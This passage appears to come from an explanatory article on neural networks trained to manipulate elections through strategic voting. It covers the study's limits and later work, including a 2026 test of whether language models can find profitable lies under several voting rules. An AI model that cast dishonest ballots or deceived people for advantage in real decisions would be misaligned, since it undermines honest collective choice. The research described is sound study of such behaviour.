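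A network's failure does not prove that the information was useless. A voter who makes the best use of limited information never does worse on average than an honest voter, because she can always vote honestly. The negative profits against Minimax and Split Cycle therefore show that those networks had not learned to do this. Their training may be partly responsible, because it rewarded them for choosing a ballot that turned out to be optimal, and a ballot that is often optimal can do badly the rest of the time. Holliday and colleagues got similar results when they rewarded any profitable lie, but they leave open whether other types of network would do better.

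The researchers repeated the training twice and found the same general pattern, but they consider this too few runs to support statistical claims about the size of the differences. The study also leaves out coalitions and elections in which several voters manipulate at once. Its method becomes impractical with more than six candidates, because six can already be ranked in 720 ways.

Later work addresses related problems. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) trains networks to act as the voting rule, aiming to make it robust to adversarial voters. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether language models can find profitable lies under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and a Copeland rule. In each of the test's 600 elections, a program checks every possible ballot to identify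 the best one. The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. The test gives the model all the other ballots, so it would measure skill at finding a lie rather than how much information a manipulator needs.
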